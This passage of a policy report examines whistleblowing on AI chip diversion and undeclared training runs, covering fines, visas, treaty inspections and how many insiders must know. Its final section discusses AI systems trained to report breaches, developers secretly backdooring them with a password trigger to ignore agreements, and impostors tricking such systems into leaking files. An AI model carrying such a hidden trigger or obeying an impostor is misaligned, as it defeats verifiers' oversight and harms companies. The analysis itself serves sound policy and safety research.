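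An anonymous reporter sees updates only by logging back in. AIWI deletes conversations in *Third Opinion* after 21 days of inactivity, which is sensible for an advice service because old messages are a security risk. But an investigation can easily go longer than that without any messages. A regulator would need to keep conversations open for months and tell reporters when to log back in.

The engineer may also have written to the wrong authority. If the invoices showed that a Chinese company owned the developer, the main breach might be of the American remote-access rule, which the AI Office cannot enforce. The Office would have to pass the facts to BIS, without the engineer's name unless the engineer agreed. A good form would have people describe what they saw and let staff decide which law applies. BIS would likewise need to send reports of undeclared training runs to Brussels or California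 instead of closing them.

### A regulator, an AI office or an independent body?

BIS is the obvious agency to receive reports about chips. It can investigate and impose fines, and it would run the programme in the Senate's bill. Rep. Kean's office says BIS often lacks the timely and credible information it needs to identify violations and start investigations, and a channel would supply some of it. But IAPS, which also supports the bill, describes BIS's ability to enforce its controls as "seriously lacking". Insiders may also hesitate to report to BIS after the Commerce Department reportedly halted its investigation of Megaspeed.

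A dedicated AI office is better at judging technical evidence. The EU placed its channel inside the AI Office, which Pingen calls the Commission's centre of expertise for AI governance. The people who read the engineer's report should know why 16,000 chips on one job matter, and the same institution can fine the developer. But it can enforce only the AI Act. Beri and Baker have in mind a single whistleblower office for the whole AI industry, so insiders wouldn't have to choose where to report. In the United States, Congress would have to create this office and decide whether it could enforce export controls itself or only pass reports to BIS.

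An independent body has the best chance of gaining insiders' trust, as NASA did among pilots, because it cannot punish anyone. There is some demand for one. Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, according to GIJN, and 55 employees used a trial version of its safe. These people came from many fields, so few are likely to have known anything about compute. But an independent body cannot order a cloud provider to produce its logs, and a charity may struggle to pay for a long legal fight with a large company.

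It would be best for the engineer if an independent body gave advice, kept the engineer's name confidential and passed on questions, while the AI Office obtained the records and decided whether the developer had broken the law. Going through the independent body would add a few days, which hardly matters once a run has finished. But a freight worker who sees servers being loaded for China should be able to write directly to BIS, because only BIS or the customs authorities could stop the shipment in time.

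## Can reporting work across borders, or when few people know?

BIS can stop a shipment of servers in Los Angeles and fine the exporter. Once the servers are in a Malaysian warehouse, BIS usually needs another government's help to seize them or collect a fine. Reporting is even harder if that government is breaking the rule, or if a project is so small that almost nobody knows about it.

### Fines that nobody can collect

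BIS can fine a foreign reseller that has no office or assets in the United States, but collecting the money may require negotiations with the reseller's government. Grunewald expects this to be slower and less effective than enforcement against American companies, because the foreign government may not share BIS's priorities.

In one case he cites, servers containing nearly 9,000 H100 chips, worth about $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The maximum fine for a diversion of that size is $600 million, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would allow an award of up to $180 million. But India has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so its government would have had little reason to help BIS collect the fine, and an Indian employee who reported the sale might have received nothing.

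BIS can act alone by adding a company to the Entity List, which cuts off its supply of American chips. That could put a reseller out of business, but it raises no money, so the informant would get no award. The owner could also register a new company and start again.

Larger foreign companies are easier to fine because, as IAPS points out, many have American assets or business partners, or depend on the US financial system. An informant at a small reseller may therefore earn more by showing what its supplier knew. Suppose a clerk can prove that a Malaysian reseller diverted a $100 million shipment, but the reseller has only $2 million and BIS has a 50 per cent chance of collecting it. At a 10 per cent share, the clerk's expected award is $100,000. If the clerk also has emails in which an American server maker's salesperson discusses the real customer, BIS could fine the server maker up to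 $200 million. Even a 10 per cent chance of that maximum fine would add $2 million to the expected award.

Local authorities can often act faster than BIS. If the scheme also breaks local law, they can arrest the people involved, as Singapore did after an anonymous tip. But any fine they impose goes to their own treasury, and the US bill gives the informant no share of it.

Cooperation can also put the informant at risk. The Senate's version of the bill lets BIS share an informant's identity with foreign police, which could be dangerous if the reseller's owner has friends in the force. BIS could reduce the risk by passing on only the location of the servers.

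### When reporting is a crime

Some countries punish people for giving information to foreign authorities. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. In 2023 China also widened its definition of espionage to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. An engineer in Shenzhen who sent a cloud provider's job logs to BIS to report a breach of American law could therefore be committing a crime in China.

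The immunity that US trade-secret law gives whistleblowers would not bind a Chinese court. A local whistleblower law might not help either, since such laws generally protect reports to a country's own authorities. Even an award could be dangerous, because a large US government payment to a Chinese bank account would be evidence against the recipient. The engineer would have to stay anonymous or leave the country.

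### Visas for informants

The United States has a visa for informants, the S visa, which Beri and Baker suggest granting to foreigners who report breaches of AI rules. *Immigration* (Ester 2007), a briefing for Congress, sets out the visa's conditions. A federal or state law-enforcement agency must apply on the informant's behalf and take responsibility for them. The information must concern a criminal or terrorist organisation. For a criminal case, the informant's presence in the United States must also be essential to an investigation or prosecution.

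The visa lasts three years, and the government cannot extend it. Holders must report to the authorities every quarter and give up most of their rights to contest deportation. They can become permanent residents if their information contributes substantially to a successful investigation. Their spouses, children and parents can come too.

A Malaysian salesperson who exposed a smuggling ring might qualify for a visa. Someone who reported that a data centre had carelessly served a Chinese-owned customer without a licence probably would not, because such a breach need not involve a criminal organisation. An informant who wants a visa also cannot stay anonymous, and may have to hand over the evidence before knowing whether any agency will apply for one.

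Congress capped the visas at 200 a year for informants on crime and 50 for informants on terrorism. According to Ester, only 511 informants entered between fiscal 1995 and May 2004, along with 332 relatives. That is little more than 50 informants a year, so the caps were not the main obstacle, though the need to find a willing agency may have been. In 2006 the Senate passed a bill that would have extended the visa to people with critical knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, but it never became law. A category for informants on AI would also need an act of Congress.

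Asylum does not require a sponsor, but applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as their political opinions. A government could reply that it is only prosecuting the whistleblower for stealing documents. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or supplement so that AI whistleblowers qualify.

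They also give precedents for special treatment. A US law of 1949 let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a law of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Governments can make room for people whose knowledge they want, but a warehouse clerk who has seen some crates would have much less to offer than a weapons scientist.

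### Whistleblowers in proposed AI treaties

No treaty limits the training of AI models, but several researchers have worked out how states could check one another's compliance if there were one. They count on insiders partly because a state could hide a data centre inside a military base, where foreign inspections and satellite images might reveal little.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Much of the technology still needs years of research, whereas states could set up a whistleblower programme quickly.

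Whistleblowers could also protect the technology from tampering, such as a state secretly altering a chip's design to defeat the security features. An expert with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing design normally leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval, which means many people would know about it. The main doubt about whistleblower programmes is that a state might manage to involve only a few loyal people.

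In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum and giving them reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They estimate that states could have such a programme ready in less than a year. Governments could promise asylum that quickly, but the channels would be harder to set up. For example, the routine visits to inspectors that Baker and colleagues propose would work only if the suspected state let the inspectors open an office and sent the right staff to see them.

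The draft treaty sets out whistleblowers' rights in the most detail. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Article X would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates at risk. Contracts meant to silence them would be void. States would have to offer them asylum or humanitarian protection, along with travel documents and safe transit.

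A credible report could lead to a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. Once the treaty's Executive Council called for one, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A day might be long enough to wipe some records, but not to dismantle a large data centre unnoticed.

However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret data centre in China, the Chinese government could block the inspection. The draft borrows the idea of these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the accused state cannot refuse one. No state has ever demanded an inspection under that power, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

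Article X also has conflicting rules on secrecy. It requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The Chinese engineer's report would therefore reach the government the engineer accused. Even without a name, the details might show who wrote it. A safer text would exempt whistleblowers' reports from the duty to share.

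The treaty's ban on retaliation is weakest when a government is itself hiding a data centre, which is also when whistleblowers need it most. Punishing a whistleblower would violate the treaty, and the council could respond by requiring more monitoring or calling for sanctions. But such a government has little reason to obey a lesser rule, and it could veto the council's response. Another country would have to provide real protection.

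The draft includes no payments for whistleblowers, and its commentary warns that compensation might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Scher's 2026 paper is more favourable to rewards and calls the SEC's programme a direct model for encouraging people to expose secret AI projects. But the SEC pays awards out of fines, and a state that hides a data centre is unlikely to pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the awards.

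### What happened to Mordechai Vanunu

Nuclear arms control offers little experience of protecting such informants. According to the commentary on the draft treaty, neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system protects informants from their own governments. The agency has benefited from intelligence that states gave it, including about undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

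Mordechai Vanunu, one of the best-documented insiders, was a technician at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985, when he was fired for left-wing activism, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel renews restrictions on nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu*. In 1986 he gave the *Sunday Times* in London a detailed account of the site and photographs he had taken inside. Experts concluded from his evidence that Israel had up to 200 nuclear warheads, according to Democracy Now!

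Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu in Italy on 30 September 1986, days before the newspaper published his story, and took him secretly to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served the full 18-year sentence, the first 11 years in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities banned him from travelling abroad and from speaking to foreigners without permission. Amnesty International reports that they jailed him again for three months in 2010 for speaking to foreigners without permission. He still could not leave Israel in May 2026, according to The Online Citizen's *The man who told the truth the world already knew* (2026).

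Vanunu, a technician with a camera, showed outsiders what was happening inside a building that no inspector could enter. But Israel kept its weapons. It had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu had not exposed a breach of it, and no international body had the power to act on his evidence. An AI treaty could give an international body that power.

Reducing the danger to the whistleblower would be harder. Vanunu had already left Israel when its agents caught him, so a visa alone might not have saved him. A host country would have to start guarding a whistleblower before the accused state learned of the report, and bring the family out as well. This one case shows why an engineer might decide that no award was worth the risk, but not how often insiders report on governments, since someone who quietly told a foreign intelligence agency might never become known.

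### How many people have to know?

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If n people know of a violation and each independently reports it with probability q, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows about a breach has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 98 per cent when 200 people know, but only 18 per cent when 10 do. The 2 per cent is purely an assumption. If the true figure were 0.5 per cent, perhaps because reporting could mean prison, the chances would fall to 63 and 5 per cent.

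Past AI models seem to have had enough contributors to make secrecy difficult. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. The commentary on the draft treaty gives 470 for GPT-5 and, for two Chinese models, 199 for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for Kimi K2. Developers define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many data-centre and supplier staff, but many of the people listed would not know whether their company had broken a rule. The commentary also quotes the head of an Amazon research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust "sub-150" people to develop a leading model.

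The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is rarely true. A government can choose the whole team for its loyalty and watch all of them. One arrest can frighten everybody, and a broken reporting channel stops every report. Colleagues may each assume that somebody else will speak up.

Suppose that half of all secret projects have teams so loyal that nobody would report, and that in the other half each person has a 4 per cent chance of reporting. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one person reports is very different for large groups.

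| People who know | Chance of a report if decisions are independent | Chance if half of all teams are completely loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

Under the second assumption, the chance of a report is at most 50 per cent, even with 1,000 people. For a treaty inspector, silence from a large workforce is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than the simple formula implies. Dependence between people's decisions can also help, since one person's report may encourage others to come forward.

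Scher describes a measure that would make it harder for employees to leave reporting to one another. A company would periodically submit statements from, for example, five or more employees in different divisions, each asserting that no banned research was active or planned. An employee who knew of such research and might have kept quiet would have to lie or refuse if asked to sign. Scher thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, which could choose five loyal employees.

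### When AI does the work

Automation could make small teams much more common. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of their research, although people still direct the work. In June 2026, Scher expected the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. Most AI research has needed both expert researchers and chips, but once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project may need only the chips.

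If each informed person independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting, automation that cut a project from 200 informed people to 20 would lower the chance of at least one report from 98 to 33 per cent. Each remaining person would have to be about nine times as likely to report to restore the chance to 98 per cent.

Some research already needs very little hardware. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced around half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. One person could run a server of that size, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every such cluster in the world. But researchers need far more chips to learn whether an idea works at full scale.

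A large training run is much harder to hide. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would take about a century to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wants to pass it in a few months needs thousands of chips, and people to install, power and repair them. Baker and colleagues expect some construction and maintenance workers, managers and overseers to remain even if AI replaces the engineers.

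But most of these workers know less about what the chips are doing. Automation would remove many of the engineers who can tell one large training run from many small ones, so it should weaken reporting about undeclared training runs more than reporting about diverted chips.

### Could AI systems report violations?

Baker and colleagues suggest that the AI systems replacing engineers could also replace human whistleblowers. Rules could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report any they detect. For example, an AI system that schedules jobs on a cluster might detect that a training run had passed a threshold and alert the regulator.

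A dishonest developer could remove this behaviour or never train it in. Baker and colleagues reply that the developer would need people to do this, and those people could report it. This is a weak safeguard if only two engineers are involved. If each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is only about 4 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart discuss the related idea of training AI systems to obey international agreements. A developer could retrain the system afterwards, or secretly train it to ignore the agreements when someone enters a password. Verifiers could repeat part of the original training to check that the developer had trained the system to comply, but current tests cannot establish how a system will behave if its developer is trying to deceive the verifiers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a dependable version could take from one to 100 years, with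 a question mark after the upper figure. For very advanced systems, they think the problem may be as hard as making AI follow human intentions in general.

An AI system that would report a breach might still be unable to do so. A secret project could run the system on computers with no outside connection, or give it false information about which licences the company holds. Using more copies of the system would not solve this, because copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, and one round of retraining could stop them all from reporting.

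False alarms would be the bigger problem at honest companies. If a developer's AI agents carried out 10 million tasks a year and wrongly reported one in 10,000, they would send the regulator 1,000 false reports each year. Companies would also worry that an outsider could pose as a regulator and trick the system into sending confidential files.

Giving AI systems a narrower role would avoid some of these difficulties. Scher proposes that they screen code, experiment logs and research documents for banned work and show human inspectors only the findings relevant to compliance. The system would not have to decide whom to contact, and the company could keep the rest of its data private. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the screening covered all of the company's work. They could try to do that at a company that had agreed to inspections, but the first warning about a data centre they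 did not know existed would probably still have to come from a person or an intelligence agency.
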